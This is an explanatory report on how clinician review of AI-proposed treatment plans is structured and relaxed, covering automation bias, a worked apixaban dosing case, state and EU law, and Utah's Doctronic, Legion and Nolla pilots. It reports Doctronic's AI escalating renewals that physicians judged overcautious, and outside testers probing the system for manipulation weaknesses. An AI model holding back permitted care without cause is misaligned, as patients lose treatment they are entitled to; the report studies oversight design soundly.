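# Tiered clinician approval of AI treatment plans: how it is designed and whether it makes care safer

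## What it means to approve an AI treatment plan

In tiered clinician approval, an AI system proposes treatment for a patient, and a licensed professional decides whether the patient gets it. Some services add further levels of review, sending doubtful proposals to a second physician, a specialist or a board. A treatment plan is any such proposal for a single patient, whether a drug and its dose, a prescription renewal, a test, a referral or a course of therapy. Each level of review is a tier, defined by who reviews the plan and what they may decide.

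Approving an AI treatment plan can mean opening the chart, phoning the patient and halving the dose, or it can mean clearing the fortieth request in a queue with one click. Whether approval makes care safer depends on which of these a service has built, so the parts of the approval process need separate names.

### How an AI comes to propose treatment

An AI can base a treatment plan on a conversation with the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's research system for medical consultations. It takes the patient's history but gives no medical advice. It then drafts a clinical note and a management plan, which a physician later opens in an interface called the "clinician cockpit". The physician does not need to be present for the conversation but remains accountable for the diagnosis and the plan. A conversation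 can reveal symptoms that are not recorded in any database, but only those the patient notices and mentions.

Another route starts from stored records, and what the AI can assess depends heavily on which records it has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a full electronic health record with the data available from Surescripts, a US network that passes prescription information between pharmacies and prescribers. The full record may hold laboratory results, blood pressures, allergies, discharge summaries and doctors' notes, while the Surescripts data show what the pharmacy dispensed. An AI with only the pharmacy data can tell that a patient has collected the same tablets every month for years, but not whether the patient's kidneys still clear the drug as they used to.

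A third kind of system uses images. Nolla Health, a company that began treating adults with acne in Utah in autumn 2026, asks patients to complete a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) explains that the software scores the severity of the acne, combines the score with the medical history and picks from eight approved treatments. It cannot compose its own prescription, which limits how bad a wrong plan can be. Treatment plans can also involve something other than drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions another approved pilot, not yet under way in October 2026, in which software will design pelvic-floor exercise and care plans.

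Real services mix these routes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts for a more recent prescription, then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects have appeared, what else the patient takes and whether they have had the usual monitoring tests. It then either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or escalates the case, which means passing the decision to a physician. In the early part of the pilot, a physician checks renewals before they go to the pharmacy. The pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can also escalate it. The AI may not start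 a drug or change an earlier plan, so if a dose is no longer right, its only correct option is to escalate.

### Four choices that define a tier

Whoever designs a tier has to decide who reviews the plans in it. A nurse practitioner, a pharmacist, a family doctor and a cardiologist could each review the same renewal and notice different things. Familiarity with the patient matters as well as job title, since a reviewer who has treated the patient for ten years knows things that a contracted physician in another city does not. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist that an organisation has to name the people responsible for oversight, train them and give them enough time to do it.

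Approval schemes also differ in when the clinician checks the plan. Under approval before release, a clinician must accept the plan before it reaches the patient or pharmacy. Under review after release, the plan takes effect at once and a clinician checks it later. Under sampled review, clinicians check only a chosen share of released plans. Approval before release can prevent a harm, while a later check can only cut it short. That may be good enough for a skin cream but far too late for a drug that causes a bleed on the second day. Sampled review protects few individual patients, but it helps estimate how often the system errs so that somebody can correct or suspend it. Gaube and colleagues make much the same distinction between real-time oversight, which acts on single outputs, and systemic oversight, which acts on the system's behaviour over many cases. Nolla plans to use all three timings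 in turn during its pilot.

A tier also needs a trigger, the rule or signal that sends a plan to a higher level of review. The trigger may be a fixed category (every blood thinner goes to a physician), a laboratory value past a threshold, a patient's answer about bleeding, the AI's own uncertainty, or a person's concern about the case. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, suggest that before launch, services sort recommendations into those they can release with standard safeguards, those a professional should confirm, and those that need escalation or referral. The idea is sensible, though they present it as a proposal still to be validated. Its obvious weakness is that a trigger can respond only to information the system holds.

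The last choice is what the reviewer can do with the plan. A reviewer may be able to accept it, edit it, reject it, ask for more information or escalate it, and many services will allow only some of these. If reviewers can only accept or reject a plan, one who spots a wrong dose of a necessary drug must choose between the wrong dose and no drug. Gaube and colleagues say the overseer has to understand when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out.

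### The hierarchies medicine already has

Doctors were approving treatment plans proposed by other people before software was involved. In teaching hospitals, a resident, a qualified doctor still training in a specialty, examines the patient and proposes treatment, and an attending physician, who has finished training, is responsible for the decision. The attending can question the resident, see the patient in person, and loosen supervision as the resident improves. g-AMIE's designers modeled it on supervised clinical practice, but an attending usually knows a particular resident's habits, and the resident can say which part of the patient's account seemed odd.

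Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who diagnose and prescribe. Some US states let them practise alone, while others require an agreement with a physician, who may co-sign notes or review a portion of charts. Much of that checking happens after the patient has gone home, so it resembles review after release or sampled review more than approval required before treatment.

Before handing over a drug, pharmacists check the dose, the patient's allergies and the other medicines on file, and they can refuse to dispense it or call the prescriber. They usually need the prescriber's agreement to change the dose. A hospital pharmacist can often look up the patient's kidney function, but a high-street pharmacist may see little beyond the prescription history.

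Tumour boards are the highest level of review in cancer care. Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists discuss a patient together and recommend treatment, which the treating doctor then discusses with the patient. A board brings several kinds of expertise to one case, but it takes many professionals' time and the case has to wait for the next meeting.

Routine prescription renewals rarely get such a thorough review. The Utah office's memorandum describes covering clinicians who work through queues of refill requests with limited review of each patient's recent laboratory results. It also notes that Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. A fair comparison has to measure AI plans with clinician approval against this routine practice as well as against review by a careful attending physician.

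### How plans and reviews go wrong

An error of commission is doing something that should not have been done, such as giving the patient the wrong drug or too much of the right one. An error of omission is leaving out something the patient needed, such as a blood test, a referral or a dose change. Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch. A reviewer can see a wrong dose on the screen and question it, but to notice a missing test, they must work out independently what the plan should contain.

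Reviewers make mistakes of their own, in both directions. The catch rate is the share of wrong plans that a reviewer stops or corrects. The false-correction rate is the share of right plans that a reviewer changes for the worse or wrongly rejects. A low false-correction rate can still do a lot of damage, because right plans usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 plans, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 15 of the 20. If the same reviewer spoils 1% of the 980 right plans, about 10 new errors join the 5 that slipped through, and the total falls from 20 to 15. At 2% it rises to about 25, and the review has added errors on balance. (Counting errors this way treats them as equally harmful, which they seldom are.)

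Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe clinicians deferring to AI output instead of exercising their own judgement, and they see a stronger tendency to do so when several AI agents agree. The bias particularly lowers the catch rate because it affects cases where the machine is wrong and the reviewer could have known.

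### One renewal on a three-tier ladder

A hypothetical 82-year-old patient weighs 70 kg and takes 5 mg of apixaban twice daily for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Apixaban lowers the risk of clots but raises the risk of bleeding. A recent blood test shows that the patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, has risen to 1.6 mg/dL.

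The US drug label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, recommends 5 mg twice daily for most people with this condition. It recommends 2.5 mg twice daily for anyone who meets at least two of these criteria: age of 80 or more, body weight of 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more (133 micromoles per litre in Pfizer's label). Until the blood test, this patient met only the age criterion, so the recommended dose was 5 mg twice daily. The patient now also meets the creatinine criterion, so the recommended dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. The US label also warns that apixaban can cause serious and sometimes fatal bleeding.

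An AI that sees only pharmacy records finds regular fills, no newer prescription and no interacting drug, so it proposes renewing 5 mg twice daily for 90 days. The dose is wrong, even though every fact in the proposal is accurate. Renewing it would be an error of commission that stems from an omission, because the plan doesn't request a current creatinine value. An interview might not help, because a patient asked about monitoring tests can truthfully reply that they had one last week.

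Suppose the service runs this ladder, with approval before release at every level.

| Tier | Who reviews | What brings a plan here | What the reviewer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse practitioner | Every proposed renewal | Accept, reject, ask for more, pass up |
| 2 | Family physician | A laboratory value past a dosing threshold, reported bleeding, or doubt at tier 1 | All of these, and edit the dose |
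| 3 | Cardiologist | A question the label does not settle | Set the final plan |

The rule about laboratory values should send the plan straight to tier 2, but it isn't triggered because the creatinine result is in a clinic's record that the AI doesn't read. The renewal therefore looks routine when it reaches tier 1. If the nurse practitioner sees only the AI's summary, they will have no reason to object and will approve the plan. The patient then collects twice the recommended dose, and the physician and the cardiologist never learn of it.

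If the nurse practitioner opens the laboratory results, the plan goes to tier 2 with a note, because tier 1 reviewers cannot edit a dose. The family physician checks age, weight and creatinine against the label and can change the prescription to 2.5 mg immediately. A cautious physician might repeat the test first, since dehydration can raise creatinine for a few days. But the patient's tablets are running out, and the label carries a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, that stopping apixaban early raises the risk of clots. Waiting is therefore also a clinical decision, and the physician may need to authorise a short supply to cover it. The cardiologist is needed only if something complicates the choice, such as repeat results around 1.5 in a patient who has already had a stroke. On the facts as given, the physician can settle the dose from the label at tier 2, and a third review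 would mostly add delay.

If review happened weekly after release, the same patient could take 14 tablets at double strength before anyone checked the plan. If clinicians reviewed a random 10% sample, there would be a 90% chance that nobody checked it at all. And if all three reviewers worked from the AI's summary, they could all approve a plan based on a single incomplete source. The ladder needs independent review, meaning review whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the AI and of earlier reviewers. The Utah office's memorandum focuses on the data instead, proposing that no apixaban renewal be released without current laboratory values on file.

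A reviewer can also wrongly change a correct plan. If the same patient had a creatinine of 1.2, age would be the only criterion met for a lower dose, so 5 mg would be correct. A reviewer who is nervous about an 82-year-old on a blood thinner might still cut the dose. This false correction would leave the patient with less protection against stroke than the label's recommended dose provides.

People disagree about how much of this tiered approval a service needs. Those who want a clinician to approve every plan can point to the Utah Medical Board (2026), which wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and to the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who argue in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) that clinicians must keep accountability for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Others would start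 by requiring approval before release, then relax the requirement in stages, beginning with low-risk treatments, as evidence of safe performance grows. A third group would rely less on clinician approval and more on other safeguards. They worry, as do Gaube and colleagues, that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

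## The case for a clinician approving every plan

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of Doctronic's prescription pilot only after the system had gone live. Its eleven members, eight doctors and three physician assistants, wrote to the state on 20 April 2026 and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Two months later the American College of Physicians (2026), a professional body for internal medicine with 163,000 members, made a narrower request. It asked the board to oppose any move to let the AI renew prescriptions without physicians, who were still checking renewals in the pilot.

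The college accepts that AI software can help with routine administrative work, and the board supports exploring its use, but both reject the idea that renewing a prescription is administrative work. The American College of Physicians lists what a doctor may have to consider: new symptoms, overdue blood tests, other illnesses, interactions, side effects, whether the patient is taking the tablets, and whether the aim of treatment has changed. Reviewing a refill request can also reveal that a patient is getting worse. A person who asks for a new reliever inhaler every three weeks, for instance, may be losing control of their asthma, and needs an appointment as well as an inhaler.

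It is hard to tell how far evidence could change the college's position. The college opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable, and it seems an AI could meet that standard. But the conditions also include "appropriate physician oversight", and the college does not say whether oversight after release would be enough. Parsons and Rodman's position, by contrast, does not depend on how well the AI performs.

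### What has to happen before release

The case for having a clinician approve every plan rests on four arguments: someone must be accountable for harm, someone must know the patient, the law reserves the decision for licensed people, and a rare catastrophe may be irreversible. Not all of these arguments require a clinician to act before the patient is treated.

Many people who hold this view care most about accountability. If a drug injures a patient, the patient is owed an explanation and perhaps compensation. Software cannot give evidence at a hearing or lose a licence, so they argue that a licensed person should be responsible for each plan. The American College of Physicians wants responsibility clearly assigned before anyone reduces physician review, and wants developers held accountable for their models' performance too. Responsibility is still not clearly assigned in much of the United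 States. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a survey of new legislation, counted about 20 state bills on liability for AI tools in the first half of the year, none of which had passed.

Accountability alone, though, does not require approval before release. Physicians already sign standing orders, which let nurses give vaccines and some other treatments without a separate order for each patient. A medical director could take responsibility for an AI's renewals in the same way and check them afterwards. Defenders of approval can reply that the director would then answer for decisions he or she did not make. A doctor who first sees a plan a week after the patient started the drug can explain it or apologise for it, but had no chance to refuse it. That is a good reason to want approval first, provided the doctor has a real chance to refuse.

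One argument for having a clinician approve every plan is that the clinician may know things about the patient that the AI cannot see. How soon the clinician needs to review the plan depends on how quickly harm would follow. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warns that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". A review the following week, or a yearly appointment, would deal with that, but would be too late for someone whose new antibiotic interacts dangerously with tonight's tablet. Approval also adds no knowledge of the patient if the physician reads only the AI's summary. The argument therefore supports reassessment by someone with access to the patient or the full record, whether at approval or at another time.

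Where the law reserves a treatment decision to a licensed person, a clinician must approve the plan before it is carried out, because a later review would come after the unlicensed act. In California, for example, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, and prescribing requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason for the drug, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The physician need not see the patient in person or talk to them live if the standard of care allows otherwise, so a physician may lawfully approve AI-drafted plans from a queue. Clinics must follow the law as it stands, but a legislature deciding whether to change it needs some other reason to keep the approval requirement.

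That reason is the possibility of a rare catastrophe. If a wrong plan could kill a patient within days, only a check before release can stop it. The college adds that agreement between an AI and its physician reviewers does not by itself establish that the AI is safe on its own. For example, suppose physicians check 500 renewals and find no dangerous one. If the true rate of dangerous plans is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 500 clean cases, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 dangerous plans in every 10,000. Lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases.

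The college's argument is weaker when it treats the renewals that physicians rejected or queried as a sign that physicians must stay involved. A rejection shows that two judgements differed, but not which was right, and the college itself points out that wrongly interrupting a treatment can cause serious harm, as wrongly continuing it can. The catastrophe argument also depends on the reviewer recognising the one dangerous plan among thousands of sound ones. The union National Nurses United says, "Every day, nurses catch the errors that would otherwise reach the bedside." But it takes experiments to establish how often a single reviewer catches the errors in AI plans.

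### Why cancer plans go to a board

Neither letter asks for a second reviewer on a renewal. The case for one is stronger the harder a treatment is to reverse, and removing a patient's larynx is permanent. Cancer treatment also draws on more knowledge than one doctor is likely to have. Someone can therefore want a nurse practitioner to approve a blood-pressure tablet and a whole tumour board to approve an AI's cancer plan without being inconsistent.

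*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compares AI recommendations with 107 board decisions on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. Overall, the models' recommendations matched the board's decisions in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases, so if a match means naming the same broad type of treatment, a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have scored 72%. The researchers also caution that a board's decision is not necessarily the only correct answer, because local habits and the patient's circumstances shape it and expert clinicians differ.

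A prospective study, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, followed 17 patients through a tumor board. The board discussed each patient and reached a decision as usual, then saw recommendations from two language models small enough to run on local computers and could revise its decision. One model matched the board on whether to aim for a cure or for relief in 16 of the 17 cases, and the other in 10. They matched the board's first choice of treatment in only 6 and 7 cases. In one case the AI improved the board's plan by pointing out a follow-up examination that nobody had done.

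These results give some support to keeping the board. If a hospital had released the models' plans directly, many patients would have received a different treatment from the one their doctors chose, though the comparison does not show which treatment was better. Larger models might also agree with the doctors more often. The head and neck study is more useful as an example of how to use AI than of how to approve its plans, because the board formed its own view first and the AI then served as the second reviewer. Agreement rates are little help in estimating how many wrong plans a board would stop if it saw the AI's plan first.

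*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* examined how ChatGPT and a tumour board departed from German treatment guidelines in 30 cases. The AI tended to depart from the guidelines in the same cases as the board, and there was only one case in which it departed seriously while the board followed them fully. The researchers suspect that these were complex cases where the guidelines leave room for discretion. If so, they are the cases in which a patient most needs several specialists to debate the options. But the same pattern would appear if the board and the AI overlooked the same things, and the board's approval would then offer less protection than its members' seniority suggests.

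### Laws that require a clinician

Several US states have written this view into law, mainly for psychotherapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids licensed professionals to let AI generate treatment plans "without review and approval". The Act does not specify when the approval must come, but it also forbids AI to hold therapeutic conversations with clients, including those to develop a treatment plan, so in practice the plan has to pass through the therapist. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The Act's definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses but not physicians, so the approval clause does not bind psychiatrists.

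The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, which took effect in August 2026, uses the same words about review and approval. It is more permissive about conversation, since an AI may communicate with a client while the therapist takes part in real time. Reading the transcript afterwards does not count as taking part. The Act also addresses part of the accountability problem, because its consumer-protection provisions do not make therapists liable for defects attributable to the AI's developer or deployer. Similar limits on AI treatment plans took effect in Maine in July 2026, according to Manatt Health.

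Vermont's legislators started with a stricter bill, which would have barred mental health professionals from using AI to generate treatment plans. The version they enacted in June, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), lets professionals use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law, provided that the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". Unlike Illinois's law, it covers physicians. A state advisory council must report by 15 January 2027 on whether the legislature should do more.

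California's new law covers medicine much more broadly, but it omits the approval requirement that an earlier version contained. An analysis by the Medical Board of California shows that in April 2026 the bill, AB 1979, required a professional to exercise independent judgement "when reviewing and approving" a decision based on AI output. The final text, which CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) shows alongside the deleted wording, requires clinics and hospitals only to take "reasonable steps" so that professionals can still exercise such judgement. It does forbid them to use AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. An AI therefore cannot prescribe on its own in a California clinic, but the law does not specify how a clinician must review what it proposes. The governor signed the bill on 30 September, according to the California Hospital Association's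 *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026), and like most California statutes it takes effect the following January.

European law is less strict about approving individual plans but stricter about who oversees them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires hospitals to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. By their analysis, most clinical AI tools are high-risk. Neither article requires a clinician to approve each plan before release. Because the Act ties the degree of oversight to the risk, a hospital could arguably comply by having a trained clinician monitor a low-risk service and step in when needed.

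Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most AI-enabled medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. That may still change, because the European Commission has proposed making medical-device law the primary framework for such products, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains.

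None of these laws requires more than one tier of approval for a treatment plan. Texas comes closest to setting different levels of review. According to Manatt Health, behaviour analysts there must personally verify all AI-generated treatment material and document that they have done so. If the AI suggests a restrictive or punishment-based procedure, the analyst must also look for less intrusive alternatives and record the reasons for the choice. This makes the review stricter but doesn't add a second tier, because the same person does it. Article 14 of the EU Act, reproduced by activemind.legal, contains a two-person rule, but it applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Where a tumour board reviews an AI's cancer plan, the requirement for that extra tier comes from outside these laws.

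### When approval is only a signature

A law can make a clinician responsible for a plan without making the clinician check it. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, warn that automation bias can turn an independent evaluator into "a procedural confirmer of machine output". Supporters of human approval acknowledge this risk. The American College of Physicians raises automation bias in its letter, and Mia Bonta, the California legislator behind AB 1979, conceded that having a human in the loop "is not a panacea". If reviewers approve nearly everything they see, review mostly delays the AI's plan and leaves clinicians to be blamed when it goes wrong.

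Defenders of approval reply that flaws in the review are a reason to improve it. Tambone and colleagues argue that nobody can meaningfully supervise a system without the knowledge, time, information and authority to challenge it. They imagine two clinicians with access to the same validated tool. One has the training, support and information needed to question its output, while the other has little beyond the tool itself. It would be unreasonable to demand the same conduct from both, so the hospital has to share responsibility for the quality of the review. On this account, requiring approval also means paying for the training, time, information and support that clinicians need to do it well.

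A regulator could test whether those conditions exist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a named physician approved every renewal, while an experiment could put plans with known errors into the physician's queue and count how many the physician approved. The American College of Physicians asks for rigorous evidence of this sort about the AI before physicians stop approving renewals, but it does not ask for the same evidence about the physicians. Without that evidence, a service cannot know how much safety it would lose if physicians stopped approving renewals.

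The reply also depends on clinicians being free to disagree with the software, which California's legislature also tried to protect. A companion bill would have let workers who provide direct patient care override an AI recommendation and barred hospitals from punishing them for it, even if the patient was harmed, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*. An amended text in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the system. The governor vetoed the bill the day he signed AB 1979, so California clinicians will have a law that protects their ability to use their own judgement but no new protection from discipline for overriding the software.

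## The case for easing review in stages

A first-year resident checks most treatment decisions with an attending physician before acting on them. By the resident's final year, the attending may only read the notes afterwards and wait for the resident to call with a problem. Some regulators and researchers want to supervise AI the same way. Clinicians would approve every plan at first, then check plans after release, then check only a sample, and each step would depend on how the previous one went.

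The best argument for easing review in stages is that having physicians approve every plan before release produces safety evidence from real patients. The American College of Physicians wants proof of safety before an AI renews prescriptions without physicians, but tests on stored records cannot show how patients answer the AI's questions or what they leave out. Under the approval rule, each case provides the AI's proposal and a physician's decision about the same patient, and the physician can still stop a bad plan. If the record stays good for long enough, a service that never relaxes the rule spends its physicians' time on plans they nearly always approve.

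*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) sets out a general scheme for easing review in three levels. At first the AI only monitors and raises alerts. Once it has proved reliable, it may make recommendations, all of which a person reviews. After convincing evidence that it behaves safely, it may act directly, but only in narrowly defined cases and under continued supervision. The paper proposes this design but does not test whether patients do better under it.

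Utah is running something closer to a trial, although it starts at the second level, with the AI proposing treatment from the first patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company and one product, for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes pilots as moving out of close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". The office also says it is less willing to test a product when the possible harm is more severe or harder to undo.

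### How Doctronic's review relaxes

The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed in October 2025 has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes to the pharmacy immediately and a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly look at clinical outcomes. In the first two phases, physicians judge whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history and screened properly for interactions, and how well it assessed symptoms.

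In every phase, pharmacists can escalate a renewal to a physician, patients can ask for a physician at any point, and the AI must escalate any case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing complications. These safeguards matter most in the last phase. If the service handles 2,000 renewals in a month, physicians will read between 100 and 200 of them and will see the others only if a pharmacist, the patient or the AI raises a concern.

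The state has since changed the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. In January, Medical Economics (2026) had already reported a rule of 250 per drug class. The office also removed flecainide (a drug for abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) from the list.

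Counting by group is an improvement, since physicians can learn little about antidepressant renewals from 250 blood-pressure renewals, but it doesn't completely solve the problem. The drug list attached to the agreement puts apixaban in the same class as aspirin. If the office uses those classes as its groups, aspirin renewals would count toward apixaban's total, and apixaban could enter phase two before physicians had checked many apixaban renewals. The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the signed agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people.

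Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will check a 10% sample in phase two. The agreement calls for review of every decision in that phase, a much stronger safeguard, and the office's account of the contract changes does not mention a switch to sampling. The 10% figure matches the upper end of the range agreed for phase three.

### Pass marks at Legion and Nolla

Two other Utah pilots use the same sequence with different numbers. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants for patients who already take them, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. Nolla Health's AI goes further than either renewal pilot by starting new treatment for acne.

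| Pilot | Approval before release | Every plan reviewed after release | Sampled review | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

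The Legion figures come from a fact sheet by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Nolla's stages come from ASCO AI in Oncology. Nolla's pass mark is the one the office gives for pilots that start new treatment. A hard stop is a condition the AI must never handle alone. Nolla's hard stops include pregnancy and severe acne.

The two accounts of Nolla's pilot differ on how many physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. ASCO describes one, while the state's general rules for such pilots require two independent physicians. If the state's version holds, an acne cream gets a stricter first review than a renewal of a blood thinner. A renewal continues something a clinician has already chosen, which is a reason to review it less strictly, but a blood thinner can do more harm. Under the state's rules, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within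 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything.

Legion's pass mark is demanding. To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, the AI can have at most four disagreements with physicians. A weaker system could still pass by luck. If physicians would disagree with 3% of its renewals in the long run, it would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing.

A pass mark based on agreement also puts pressure on reviewers to agree with the AI. If the company employs them, as Doctronic does, each objection brings their employer closer to failing. Doctronic's signed agreement lists what the company must measure, including agreement with physicians, technical success and later customer satisfaction, but doesn't set a passing score. The office must approve each advance, but outsiders cannot tell beforehand what result would lead it to refuse.

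### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed those requests. Either the first or the second physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals.

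For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals and escalate 280. The first physician would approve about 655 of the 720 and ask for more information on the other 65. The second physician would clear about 43 of those 65, leaving about 22 that neither physician would approve with the information available. Physicians judged 31% of escalations overcautious, which would be about 87 of the 280.

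The second physician never saw the 655 renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could overrule the first physician's objections but could not find errors the first had missed. It could raise the reported agreement above 91% but not lower it. If the first physician had clicked "approve" on all 720 without reading them, the reported agreement would have been 100%, and the second physician would have had nothing to review. To find missed errors, the company would need to also give the second physician some of the approved renewals, mixed in with the disputed ones and without the first physician's verdict.

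Doctronic's AI would fail the pass mark the state set for Legion on either figure, although the two pilots may count requests for more information differently. The State of Utah takes a more favourable view in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the Medical Board, which report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Establishing that would require two physicians to judge the same random set of cases. In the published results, the second physician judged only disputed cases and disagreed with the first in about two-thirds of them.

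Both percentages also concern renewal decisions based on the information the AI had gathered. A physician could reasonably approve the 82-year-old patient's apixaban renewal from that information and still be wrong, because nobody had seen the creatinine result. The requests for laboratory results suggest that some reviewers noticed such gaps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addresses these gaps in its memorandum on access to records.

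The sample is also small, according to Fierce Healthcare, which doesn't give the number of cases. If the 97% came from 100 renewals, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would be roughly 96% to 98%. The physicians who made the judgements work for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party validate the company's data, but its slides for the Board contain no results from either.

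The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had not heard of any serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic analysed the cases where physicians disagreed with the AI and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

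Physicians were still approving every prescription renewal seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare, though in July the company expected to move to automated refills soon. This slow progress supports the state's claim that it does not advance pilots on a fixed timetable. It also means that the five-month results come entirely from the phase in which a physician could stop the AI's mistakes. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and the office had to approve any extension.

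The overcautious escalations make it tempting to move faster. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state calls overcaution welcome in a new system and says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. But Medical Economics reported that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and could send patients whose requests the AI had not cleared to a free video visit with a physician. Under those terms, Doctronic saves money whenever it avoids a visit by escalating less.

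If Doctronic tuned its AI to release all 87 of the overcautious cases, its renewals per 1,000 requests would rise from 720 to 807. More than a tenth of them would be cases the earlier version had held back from automatic renewal. The physicians may well have been right about those 87, but the earlier record would no longer describe the system in use.

### What a clean record can show

If a phase ends with no serious harm to any patient, the rule of three (the 3/*n* calculation used earlier for clean cases) gives an upper limit on the true rate of serious harm. For Doctronic, the limit is about 1.2% for the first 250 patients and about 0.3% for the next 1,000. For Nolla, it is about 3% for the first 100 patients and 0.6% for the next 500.

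Even the 1.2% needs careful interpretation in phase one, because a physician can stop a dangerous renewal before it harms the patient. A run of unharmed patients therefore reflects how the AI and the physician perform together, but the decision to move to phase two depends on how the AI would perform without a physician to stop dangerous renewals. To estimate that, the service has to count the AI's dangerous proposals, and it can count only those that physicians recognise.

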